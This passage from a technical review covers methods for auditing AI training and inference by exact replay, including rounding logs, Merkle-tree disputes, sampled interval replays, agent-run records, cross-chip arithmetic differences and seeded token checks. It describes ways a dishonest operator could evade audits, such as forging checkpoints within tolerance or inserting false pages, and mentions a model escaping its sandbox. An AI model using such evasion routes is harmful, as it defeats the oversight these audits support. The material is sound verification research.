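The settings are all switches or version choices in existing software, so an operator could record them in a few lines. With them, two independent runs produced identical curves. Matching hashes of the final weights would have been stronger evidence, because a curve shows only one number per step.

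The experiment covered one dense model with 8 billion weights. At the time, SGLang's deterministic mode supported at most two GPUs per layer. LMSYS measured the slowdown for inference but not for the training settings, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Two training runs can match bit for bit and still contain the same mismatch between inference and training. Inference and training use different kernels, so they may assign different probabilities to the same answer. The model then learns from answers that effectively came from a slightly different model. Hatta credits the slime experiment with eliminating this mismatch, but LMSYS listed that as future work.

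### Logging rounding decisions

An earlier experiment considered a trainer and an auditor who own different types of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) found that repeated training runs matched on one type of GPU but not across types, even with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Proof-of-learning, an older method, allowed for such differences by accepting checkpoints that were close enough. Other researchers then showed that a dishonest trainer could forge checkpoints within the tolerance.

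Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor's rerun to match the original training run exactly. Their trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips. The method fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers, the trainer's chip might get 2.4999, which rounds to 2, while the auditor's gets 2.5001, which would round to 3. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and also rounds to 2.

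The trainer logs a rounding direction only for values close enough to a rounding boundary and writes "ignore" for the rest, because copying every direction could give the auditor a different result. For example, if the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2 and the auditor gets 1.9999, copying that direction would produce 1.

To test this, the team trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on Shakespeare. The results matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs. The team had to write their own version of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because PyTorch's random number function did not always produce the same output on long inputs, even with the same seed.

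The log takes up a lot of space. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and fit into one byte, which can hold 256 values. With this encoding and ordinary compression, the log needed 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. At that rate, training ResNet-50 for 100 passes through its 50,000 images, in batches of 64, would produce about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor used almost none of the log, making an average of about 25 corrections per step out of roughly 456 million entries for ResNet-50, and 21 out of 92 million for GPT-2.

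For GPT-2, proof-of-learning would have needed 2.78 gigabytes per step to save the weights, about 140 times as much as the log. However, the log grows with the number of tokens in each step, and this test used only 512. If the log grew in proportion, it would take up about 39 gigabytes for a step with a million tokens, even for such a small model.

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. With coarser rounding, the auditor needed no corrections in either task, though training slowed further. Coarser rounding might make the log unnecessary, but only if the parties could predict that no result would straddle a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

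A dishonest trainer can also use the log to choose among up to 2ⁿ models that would all pass the audit, if it knows the auditor's GPU and finds n values close to a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk small because these models all still come from the agreed data and settings. They also found that differences between GPUs changed a model less than changing the data order did.

### Finding the first disagreement

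If the two results differ, Srivastava and colleagues use a Merkle tree to find where they diverged, so that a judge doesn't have to repeat the whole run. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one top hash remains. If the auditor's top hash matches, so do all the checkpoints. If not, the parties work down the tree, each time choosing the half that contains the first mismatch. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first mismatched checkpoint in ten rounds. The judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

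*Verde*'s RepOps library fixes the order of addition, so the parties don't need a rounding log. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, two providers carry out the same training. They search for the step where they disagree, then for the first differing operation within it, and a referee runs that one operation. The method requires at least one of the two providers to be honest.

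Gensyn says it already uses Verde and RepOps in Judge, its system for checking model evaluations. Its account includes no results from a large training run.

### Auditing one interval at a time

Having two providers train the same model doubles the computation. Gensyn therefore suggests that one provider do all the training and another replay a randomly chosen part of it, much as Baker and colleagues proposed for governments. A careful version would work like this:

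1. Before training, the operator sends the auditor hashes of the code, the software, the starting weights and the training data in the order of use.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends the hash of each one immediately. The checkpoints include everything needed to restart.
3. After training, the parties draw one interval at random, using a method that neither side controls.
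4. The operator supplies the checkpoint from the start of that interval, the data used in it and the run record, including the arrangement of chips and any restarts.
5. The auditor checks these files against the earlier hashes, replays the interval and compares the hash of the result with the operator's next hash.

Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and 5% of them are false. An auditor who replays 59 randomly chosen intervals has a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval, and uses 5.9% of the original computation.

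Shorter intervals between checkpoints reduce the compute needed for each replay but require more storage. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. If the operator stores all three as 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes 1.2 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints take 1.2 petabytes. With deterministic training, the operator can save space by keeping all the hashes but only every tenth checkpoint. If the auditor asks for one of the others, the operator can recreate it from the nearest earlier checkpoint it kept.

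An auditor can test step 600,000 of a training run without repeating the previous 599,999, because a complete checkpoint contains everything from the past that the next step needs. This answers the objection from some critics that no low-compute sampled check can work for training because training is stateful, meaning that each step depends on all the earlier ones. If the starting weights are correct and every interval correctly turns one checkpoint into the next, the final weights must be correct as well.

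The critics' objections about resources and coverage are stronger. To replay even a short interval, the auditor may need as many chips as the operator used, arranged in the same way, or a slower method that reproduces the order in which those chips added numbers. Random replay will also probably miss a single false interval, such as the join between two spliced runs that Baker and colleagues warned about. In the example above, the 59 replays would have a 5.9% chance of finding it. Random replay is therefore much better at exposing an operator that used undeclared data throughout training than one that made a single substitution. Baker and colleagues suggest a less compute-intensive test of every interval, which would help to catch single substitutions.

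Gensyn relies on penalties that far exceed the payment for the work. If one interval in 1,000 is false and the auditor replays one, the chance of detection is 0.1%, so the penalty must be more than 1,000 times what the operator gains by cheating. A company might enforce this by holding a large deposit, but an equivalent between rival governments is hard to imagine.

Hardware errors create another difficulty because they can leave the same pattern as a deliberate substitution. If a memory error changes a weight during interval 412, that interval will fail every replay, while interval 413 will pass because it starts from the altered checkpoint. Hashes of intermediate results from the original run would narrow down where the difference arose, but the operator would have to compute them during that run because it cannot recreate a transient fault later.

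Some kinds of misconduct would go undetected even if the auditor replayed every interval. If the declared data include examples that teach the model a hidden harmful behaviour, the replay will reproduce that behaviour, so the auditor also has to inspect the data. An operator could also train several models with different seeds and declare only the one it prefers. Sending hashes before training reveals this only if the auditor also learns about the other runs.

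Recent evidence on training is still limited. Cankaya's 2026 experiments covered only inference. Cankaya says developers of leading models already prefer deterministic kernels for training, but cites only DeepSeek's report, which describes one company's practice. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an operator prove that it trained correctly without anyone repeating the run, were still far slower than retraining when Srivastava and colleagues compared them.

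### Which parts of an agent run can be replayed

AI research also includes evaluations and experiments with agents, which often use the live internet. Hydari and Iqbal separate the sources of variation in an agent by layer, and the layers differ in how much an auditor can repeat:

| Part of the run | What an auditor can do | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | Replay it | The model, context, sampling settings and random number state |
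| The model's arithmetic | Replay it if the operator controls the server | The run record for the inference engine |
| Assembling the model's context | Freeze it | Saved instructions, memory, search results and tool list |
| Turning the model's text into actions | Usually replay it | The same parser, validation rules and timing |
| Replies from files and databases | Freeze them | Snapshots or recorded replies |
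| Replies from live websites and people | Only record them | The full reply and its time |
| Effects such as a refund or a sent email | Only record them | A log of what happened |

Recording the seed is not enough, even for the first row. Each random choice advances the random number generator, so an extra retry earlier in the run can change a later token. The record should include the generator's state before each call to the model.

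Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's interaction with its surroundings as

Oᵣ = 𝓔(Aᵣ; Eᵣ).

Here Aᵣ is the agent's action in round r, Eᵣ is the state of the outside world at that moment, and Oᵣ is the reply the agent receives from the system 𝓔 that carries out the action. No one can restore Eᵣ for a live website, so a replay has to use the recorded Oᵣ. This works only until the agent departs from the recorded actions. If it enters a new search term in round 5, for example, the record contains no reply to that search.

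An auditor can avoid this by checking each round separately. For example, the auditor gives the model the recorded context for round 5, compares the output with the record, and then moves on to the recorded context for round 6 whether or not the round 5 output matched. Cankaya used the same approach for individual tokens. The recorded contexts serve the same purpose as checkpoints in training, so the auditor can check a random sample of rounds.

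Such a replay tests the operator's model and software but does not show that a website returned the page in the log. An operator could insert a false page and still reproduce everything that followed. To verify the page, the auditor needs evidence from outside the operator's system, such as a reply signed by the website or hashes taken of the network traffic at the time.

Hydari and Iqbal want the log for each round to include the context, the model's output, the action the software extracted from that output, the outcome of any validation checks, tool results, retries, guardrail decisions and state changes. An auditor would also need the inference engine's run record, the random number state and the timing of each event. Timing matters because a slower server can trigger a time limit and change what the agent does next. A deterministic mode that slows the engine could therefore change the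 outcome of an evaluation.

An evaluation record should also specify the exact tasks, the scoring program, the number of attempts, the contents of the sandbox and what the sandbox could reach. The last item matters because a model that gets outside the sandbox is no longer being tested under the recorded conditions.

Exact replay is less useful for measuring how well an agent usually performs, because a lucky run can be perfectly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal recommend measuring success rates and variation over many runs, and using deterministic runs to find out why behaviour changed. They also suggest distinguishing differences in wording from differences in action.

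### Reproducible builds for models

Hatta would go beyond better records and define an open model partly by whether it can be rebuilt. This would extend reproducible builds from ordinary software to models, treating the training code, data, settings and other inputs as the source code and the weights as the compiled program.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | How the finished model behaves |
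| Code, weights and enough information about the data to build a similar system, as the Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires | Whether a similar method gives a similar model |
| All 17 components in the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, including raw data, checkpoints and logs | Each part of the method, but with no guarantee of getting the same weights |
| A reproducible build, as Hatta proposes | Whether the declared inputs produce exactly these weights |

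Hatta's proposal has seven requirements, which include a complete list of inputs, a deterministic training process, and independent organisations that rebuild models and publish the hashes, as testers already do for the Debian operating system. Systems that modify themselves would have to keep a signed log of every change, and each modified version must remain reproducible. Hatta acknowledges that this last requirement is a research goal that no existing design is known to meet.

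The remaining requirements concern hardware and cost. Hatta accepts that full reproducibility of a model with a trillion weights would be unrealistic for most organisations at 2026 prices. He would start with small specialised models and let outsiders rebuild only samples of a longer training run. This could still favour large companies that can afford the equipment. To address this, Hatta proposes scaling the requirements to the model's size and purpose, and having neutral organisations run the tests.

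Where exact repetition is impractical, developers could declare a "reproducibility budget" that states how large a numerical difference they allow and which statistical test they will use. This may be good enough for scientists who trust one another, but a dishonest developer could deceive an auditor with a forgery that stays within the permitted difference, the same weakness that proof-of-learning had.

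Data are a harder problem, since copyright and privacy law often prevent developers from publishing their training text. For this reason, the Open Source AI Definition accepts a description of the data instead of the data itself, but Hatta points out that similar data will not produce identical weights. A trusted auditor with confidential access could still replay selected intervals of training, though the public would have to rely on the auditor's findings.

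Hatta did not rebuild a model to test the proposal. Developers would have to either name the hardware a rebuild requires or supply replacement libraries that give the same results on other hardware. Srivastava and colleagues got matching runs on a single type of GPU, so the first option is already feasible for small models. However, outsiders could rebuild the model only as long as someone kept the required chips working.

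## Attempts to get identical results across chips and vendors

Most of the exact replays described so far used the same model of chip as the original run, but an auditor can't always get that model, because operators buy from several suppliers and older chips go out of production. An auditor who distrusts a supplier may also want to check results on another supplier's hardware. Moving to another chip usually changes the bits of the result. Alves and colleagues found that none of their outputs matched between an A100 and an H100.

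Engineers have tried either to emulate the original chip in software or to make every chip add numbers in the same order. Both approaches have to deal with differences in hardware, libraries and compilers.

### Addition fixed in silicon

AI chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers with a single instruction. NVIDIA calls them Tensor Cores and AMD calls them matrix cores. A programmer can choose which numbers go into a matrix unit, but not how the unit adds them up. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) therefore concludes that no software setting can make these units give the same results on different devices.

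The manufacturers don't document the details, so researchers work them out by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tests which of 16 products an NVIDIA unit adds together in one step. The researchers set some of the products to about a million, with signs that cancel, and the rest to about a millionth. If the unit adds the large numbers separately, they cancel and the small ones survive, but if it adds all the numbers at once, the small ones are lost. By trying every possible subset, the researchers found that the A100 adds eight products to the running total and then the other eight, while the H100 adds all 16 in one step.

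The units also keep different numbers of binary digits. In an example by Badash and colleagues, the unit adds four products whose exact sum is 0.002: 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. It lines up all the products with the largest one and cuts off any binary digits beyond a fixed position. On the A100, the smallest step it can keep next to 65,504 is 1/512, or about 0.00195. Both 0.001s are smaller than this, so the unit drops them and returns 0. The H100 keeps one more binary digit, so its smallest step is 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. It cuts each 0.001 to 0.00098 and returns 0.00195.

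(Badash and colleagues' introduction reports 0 for the L40S and 0.0020 for the A100. They later found that these two chips add in the same way, so the second result probably came from an H100 or from different software.)

AMD's chips differ from NVIDIA's and from one another. Khattak and colleagues' results for 16-bit FP16 inputs include:

| Chip | Products added in one step | Digits kept while adding | When the running total is added | Final rounding |
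|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 binary places | With the products | Cuts off the rest |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | 25 binary places | With the products | Cuts off the rest |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | With the products | To the nearest value |
| AMD MI210 and MI250 | 2, then the two pairs together | Rounds after every addition | After the products | To the nearest value |
| AMD MI300A and MI300X | 8 | 24 binary places | After the products | To the nearest value |

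The errors differ systematically between vendors. In simulated multiplications that built high-precision results from 16-bit pieces, Khattak and colleagues found that NVIDIA's B200 had consistently larger errors than the AMD chips, and that the gap grew as the sums got longer. They attribute this to NVIDIA's chip cutting off digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), by Khattak and Mikaitis, suggests why the designs vary so much. When NVIDIA introduced its first Tensor Cores in 2017, no standard covered arithmetic that mixes short and long number formats. The existing standard would have required rounding after every addition, which needs extra circuitry, and AI models usually tolerate rounding errors.

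### Approximations, closed libraries and compilers

The existing standard, IEEE 754, specifies how chips round basic operations such as addition and multiplication, but Cankaya notes that it leaves chipmakers free to approximate functions such as exponentials and sines. Language models use exponentials in every attention layer, and many use sines and cosines to mark each token's position. NVIDIA's chips have fast circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots, and Cankaya found that these circuits' results could be off by up to two units in the last binary place. Sines and cosines come from a software library, and different versions of it can give different results for some inputs.

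Closed libraries are another obstacle. NVIDIA's cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and selects one according to the shape of the matrices. Cankaya looked for a pattern in these selections and found none. The choice of kernel can change the results even on a single chip. Cankaya compared cuBLAS with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source collection of matrix kernels, on an L40 with a 256-token text. After one of the multiplications in a layer, 71% of the values differed, typically by one or two units in the last place.

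Compilers cause differences when they fuse two operations into one. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The product is 1.5129. If the computer rounds it to 1.51 before subtracting, the answer is 0. A fused operation rounds only at the end, so the answer is 0.0029. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's compiler had fused a multiplication and an addition that the programmer had written in separate functions of an attention kernel. An auditor who followed the source code line by line would have rounded twice and got different bits.

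Because so many layers affect the output, a chip's name is a poor guide to whether its results will match another's. Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B on seven NVIDIA products. The H200 matched both versions of the H100 exactly, so an auditor could use one to check the other, at least with the software Cankaya used. The A40 and A100 gave different results, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The A100 also differed from the L40S. Badash and colleagues found that these two chips' matrix units add in the same way, so some of that difference probably came from the library's choice of kernels or from the approximated functions.

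### What a software update changes

Some updates don't change the results. Cankaya ran the same model on A100s with versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming layer, and got identical bits in all 29 layers sampled. The cuBLAS release notes listed no additions for the A100. Minor firmware differences also had no effect.

A larger jump, from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, changed the model's hidden states (the internal values passed from layer to layer) by 1% to 5%, and the difference built up through the layers. A footnote in the same paper gives the later version as 12.0. Cankaya attributes the change to cuBLAS 12.0, whose release notes list new kernels for Hopper chips, changes that affect which kernel the library selects, and a bug fix for Ampere chips. This explanation is plausible, but Cankaya inferred it from the release notes and did not test it by switching off each change separately.

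An auditor therefore can't tell from a version number alone whether an update matters. Running reference prompts on both versions and comparing hashes would be a reasonable check, but it would cover only the matrix shapes those prompts used.

### Emulating the original chip

Badash and colleagues turned their findings into a program that reproduces the matrix multiplication of NVIDIA's Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace chips on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' results in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 blocks. The researchers left attention, chips from other vendors and integration into a complete model to future work.

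Cankaya went further and emulated Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers. The matrix-unit rules came from Khattak and Mikaitis and from Xie and colleagues, who had modelled both NVIDIA and AMD chips. Cankaya then had to reproduce everything around them:

1. For the approximated functions, Cankaya recorded the chip's actual outputs. The table for exponentials covers every possible 32-bit input and takes up 4 gigabytes.
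2. For cuBLAS, Cankaya asked the library which kernel it would select for each matrix shape and stored the answers in a catalogue. Building it takes minutes for a given model, and the selected kernels turned out to add in one of four ways.
3. The emulator fuses operations where the compiler does, and rounds values to the 16-bit BF16 format wherever the GPU writes them to memory.

The results were very good, though Cankaya tested some parts of the model on more chips than others:

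| What Cankaya emulated | Chips | Difference from the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, which processes each token separately | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | None, apart from the H100 case below |
| Attention block with 4,000 tokens, 71 million values | A100 | None |
| Whole model with 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | None |
| One feed-forward multiplication with 100 tokens, using cuBLAS | H100 | 37.9% of values |

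The H100 mismatch arose because, for short texts, cuBLAS sometimes selects a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet. These kernels are deterministic, so researchers could probably work out their order of addition with the kind of tests they used on the matrix units, but Cankaya hasn't done so.

The emulator doesn't cover training, and it doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the design behind many of the largest systems. Cankaya read the code that assigns tokens to experts in one such model and found only types of calculation that the emulator already supports. However, vLLM replaces part of this code with a combined kernel, and the emulator would still have to reproduce that kernel's order of addition.

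AMD chips are another gap. Khattak and colleagues have since published models of three generations of AMD matrix units, which supply the lowest layer of an emulator. The emulator would still need to reproduce AMD's approximated functions, kernel choices and compiler behaviour. AMD's libraries are open source, which should make its kernel choices easier to reproduce than NVIDIA's.

Passing many tests doesn't prove that such a model is exact. One version of Khattak and colleagues' MI300 model passed a million random tests in each 16-bit format, then failed one of the next 1.25 million FP16 tests because it missed a detail of the rounding. The corrected version passed 10 million, from which they calculate with very high confidence that fewer than 1.4 tests per million would produce a mismatch. A language model with 4 billion weights would need about 500 million of the tested steps for each token,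 so a rate within that limit could still mean hundreds of errors per token. The true rate may well be zero. Random inputs also differ from the values in a real model, so Cankaya's comparison on actual model data is valuable.

### The cost of emulation

An emulator is far slower than a GPU, but an auditor only has to run it on a random sample. Checking Cankaya's sample of 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, would take about three large server processors running around the clock for the arithmetic alone. Cankaya expects reproducing the order of addition to increase this at least tenfold, to about 30 processors or more.

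The number of processors needed rises quickly with longer texts and larger samples. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the estimate is 275 processors for the arithmetic, or about 2,750 after the same tenfold increase, which is well above the "tens to hundreds" that Cankaya mentions elsewhere in the paper. All these figures assume the processors sustain 60% of their peak speed, and the factor of ten is an estimate, so a timed run could change them considerably.

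Even the higher figure might be acceptable to a government checking a rival's data centres, but it would be harder to justify for a scientist confirming a published result. Badash and colleagues suggest that a version using whole-number arithmetic on GPUs would be faster, though they haven't built it.

### Making every chip follow one order

Gensyn's RepOps library avoids emulation by fixing the order of addition. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip work on many sums at once, in any order, but adds the terms within each sum one after another. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices produces more than a million sums, enough to keep a GPU busy. Smaller matrices leave much of the chip idle, and RepOps took about three times as long as ordinary software on 256-by-256 matrices.

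The library also has its own versions of exponentials, sines and similar functions, because the built-in versions can differ between chips. *Verde* cites RepDL, released by Microsoft in 2023, as the first open-source library to fix the order of operations in this way.

The measured overhead varies widely. For large matrices, *Verde* gives it as under 30% in one place, 30% to 60% in another, and 35% to 70% in the detailed results. For complete models, the extra running time compared with PyTorch was:

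| Model and task | T4 | A100 (40 GB) | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), inference | 74% | 84% | not tested |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | not tested |
| Llama with 1 billion weights, inference | 218% | 58% | not tested |
| Llama with 1 billion weights, training | 374% | 67% | not tested |
| Llama with 8 billion weights, inference | not tested | not tested | 98% |
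| Llama with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | not tested | not tested | 126% |

Gensyn's developers observe that RepOps does relatively better on larger models. On the A100, its overhead was lower for the smaller Llama than for DistilBERT, but the larger Llama, run on a card with more memory, had a higher overhead than the smaller one.

These percentages also understate how much a commercial service would slow down if it switched to RepOps. Both sides of the comparison used 32-bit numbers, while most services use shorter formats. RepOps works only on hardware that follows a common arithmetic standard, so it can't use the matrix units that process those formats. According to Badash and colleagues, NVIDIA's matrix units are at least ten times as fast as its ordinary cores for some calculations.

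This also explains how RepOps can succeed even though Khattak and colleagues say that software can't make different chips match. Their statement applies to matrix units, which RepOps doesn't depend on. However, they found that AMD's matrix units, given 32-bit inputs, add one product at a time and round to the nearest value on all three generations tested. A fixed-order library might be able to use these units without giving up exact results.

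All four GPUs in the published RepOps benchmarks came from NVIDIA, so the benchmarks don't show whether RepOps works across vendors. Gensyn has also published a demonstration in which certain Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU. RepOps supported only one GPU per machine when *Verde* appeared in February 2025. To split a model across several GPUs, the parties would have to agree on how to divide each operation and in what order to combine the parts.

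### Settling disputes with Verde

Verde's referee settles a dispute between two providers by repeating only the first operation on which they disagree. This works only if honest providers always get identical bits. Otherwise, the first difference might come from rounding, and the referee would blame an honest provider.

The providers can save perhaps 20 checkpoints rather than every step, and compare hashes to find the interval where their results first differ. They then rerun that interval with 20 new checkpoints, and repeat until they reach a single step. Each provider reruns less than 6% of the training. With 100 checkpoints at a time, this falls to about 1%, but storing the weights of an 8-billion-weight model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

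The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, which suits a small customer who couldn't afford to repeat the job. Gensyn estimates that the whole process, including the second provider, costs less than ten times as much as a single unchecked run, compared with at least 10,000 times as much for the cryptographic proofs available when *Verde* appeared.

Gensyn has since packaged RepOps into a product called the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE). *Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) says that it supports more than 40 open models and produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and settings. Another party can validate the receipt, which only confirms that nobody has altered it, or verify it by rerunning the job. The output is said to be the same on all "supported hardware". These are the company's own claims, and the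 announcement doesn't list that hardware or give any speed measurements.

### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

Large AI companies already run the same model on chips from different vendors. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, partly to get enough capacity. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users received worse answers in August and early September of that year.

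The first fault was a routing error, unrelated to differences between chips, that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model. The other two faults occurred on TPUs. One began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user asking a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

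The third fault had a longer history. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32-bit numbers. By default, Google's XLA compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the same calculation could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

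In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after the method, or whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved some other operations to 32-bit arithmetic, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

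Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" for its platforms, but it describes the aim as equal quality rather than bit-identical results. Its quality tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. If the platforms had been designed to give identical results, a routine comparison of their outputs could have revealed a mismatch without any judgement about quality. With ordinary software, such a comparison would be useless because correctly working platforms also give different results.

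An auditor would have faced the same difficulty. If a record omitted the type of chip used, a rerun on a GPU might not match an answer from a TPU, whether or not the TPU was working properly. But a perfect replay on the original TPU software would have reproduced the faulty answer and confirmed only that the operator had reported it honestly.

### What shared formats leave open

The industry already has several common formats, but they standardise different things:

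| Format or language | What it makes common | What can still change the bits |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 754 | Rounding of basic operations | Order of addition; exponentials and sines |
| 8-bit floating-point formats | The value each pattern of bits stands for | How the chip multiplies and adds those values |
| ONNX | The model as a graph of named operations | The kernels that carry out each operation |
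| StableHLO, a format for passing models to compilers such as XLA | The operations and number types the compiler receives | The order and precision in which the compiled program calculates |
| Triton | The source code of a kernel | Compiler decisions and the matrix unit's internal order |

ONNX is useful to an auditor because it gives both parties the same graph of operations. Verde uses such a graph to find where two providers first disagree. But a shared graph alone is not enough, because it does not specify how each operation adds its numbers. Gensyn needs RepOps for that, and REE converts ONNX models into PyTorch programs before substituting its own operations.

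Anthropic encountered a similar gap with XLA. The company's model specified BF16 for probabilities, but the compiler was allowed to use a more precise format. When the compiler did so, different parts of the program no longer agreed. A numerical specification would therefore have to prohibit unrequested increases in precision as well as decreases.

Even formats with the same name may not match. Khattak and colleagues note that AMD's MI300 chips encode 8-bit numbers differently from the standard published by the Open Compute Project, an industry group. In the E4M3 variety, the largest value is 240 on the MI300 and 448 in the industry standard. The same pattern of bits usually represents half the value on the MI300, so an auditor who copied the weights without converting them would be running a different model.

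None of these layers specifies every rounding step and the order of all additions, so none is a complete numerical specification. The closest is RepOps, which belongs to one company and, in its published form, covers 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

### The dispute over stack-wide exactness

Critics doubt that exact replay could ever work across an entire industry. In a 2026 exchange with Cankaya, one argued that every component has to be exact at the same time, including the framework, mathematical libraries, communication between chips, custom kernels and data pipeline. Any update might introduce a variation that breaks exact replay, so operators would have to freeze the whole stack or keep testing it indefinitely. The critic expected this burden to fall on honest and dishonest operators alike and to drive serious work onto unmonitored machines.

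Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers want identical results anyway because they make training more stable. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where deterministic settings are not the default and each step depends on the previous ones.

The evidence supports much of Cankaya's case on inference. The exceptions include PyTorch's default settings, which gave Qi and colleagues different answers, and some kernels for integer weights, where Cankaya found the same problem. Updates can also change results, as the critic says and Cankaya's own CUDA test shows, but earlier records remain valid if the auditor can still run the old version. This requires keeping old software available, which is less of a burden than forbidding new software.

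Checkpoints allow part of a training run to be replayed without repeating the earlier steps, but they don't reduce the number of components that must behave identically. In the LMSYS and slime experiment, repeating a run on one type of chip required changing settings in six components. Nobody has shown an exact match between a large training run on one vendor's chips and a replay on another's.

### What vendors would gain and lose

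Chipmakers have some reasons to cooperate. Customers such as DeepSeek want repeatable results for debugging, and NVIDIA already offers a setting that makes certain sums match across its own GPUs. Publishing the order in which their chips add numbers would also reveal little that competitors couldn't discover, since several research groups have worked it out without inside information.

A binding numerical specification would require more of vendors. Between the A100 and the H100, NVIDIA doubled the number of 16-bit products that its matrix unit adds in one step. A rule based on the A100 would have forced NVIDIA either to keep the old grouping or to build a second mode for auditors. AMD would have had to copy the addition order of NVIDIA, its main competitor, or persuade NVIDIA to adopt AMD's. Vendors compete on speed, so they are unlikely to accept such limits unless large customers or governments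 insist.

Documentation would be an easier first step. If vendors published how each matrix unit adds, which kernel each library version selects and what the compiler fuses, auditors could build emulators without months of guesswork. Vendors could still change their designs, as long as they updated the documents. Auditors would also have to test the documents for errors. Khattak and colleagues found that Xie and colleagues' published description of the MI300 gave 31 binary places for one rounding step, when both the hardware and Xie and colleagues' own program used 32.

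Freezing software versions would spare auditors much of this work but deprive operators of improvements. The cuBLAS release that probably changed Cankaya's results also contained new kernels for Hopper chips and a correction for Ampere chips. Anthropic made several changes to its serving system in the last week of August 2025, some of which introduced faults. Freezing the system before those changes would have prevented the faults, but freezing it a few days later would have blocked the repairs.

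Keeping an archive is more practical, but the number of chip and software combinations grows quickly. An operator that uses three kinds of chip and installs four software releases in a year would need up to twelve tested configurations, each with its own emulator settings or working hardware. No published estimate covers the cost of maintaining such an archive for a large AI company.

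## Tests of audits that tolerate differences or use cryptographic proofs

An auditor who lacks the operator's exact chip and software can still rerun the work and accept the operator's result if the rerun comes close enough to it. This avoids most of the effort of archiving old versions or building emulators. But the auditor has to set the tolerance, and a dishonest operator can cheat within it. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the rerun, but they need far more computation than the work they check.

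### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Much of the randomness in a model's reply disappears if both sides use the same random seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a check on this. (The name stands for "divergence from reference".) Like SGLang's deterministic mode, vLLM uses the seed to compute the pseudorandom numbers that it adds to the logits. An auditor with the seed can recreate those numbers, so the check, called Token-DiFR, works as follows:

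1. The auditor feeds the prompt and the operator's finished reply into its own copy of the model. A single prefill pass gives the logits for every position.
2. At each position, the auditor adds the pseudorandom numbers and finds the token it would have picked.
3. If the operator picked the same token, the score is zero. If not, the score is the difference between the two tokens' totals, up to a fixed maximum.
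4. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Suppose "Queens" has a total of 10.5 on the auditor's machine and "New" has 10.4. If the operator's reply contains "New", the score is only 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of 6.0 would score 4.5, which is much harder to explain.

The operator does no extra work, and the auditor's single pass often runs three to five times as fast as generating the reply. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

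Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. They ran each model honestly on different chips and software, then introduced faults, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits or the KV cache to 8 bits. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

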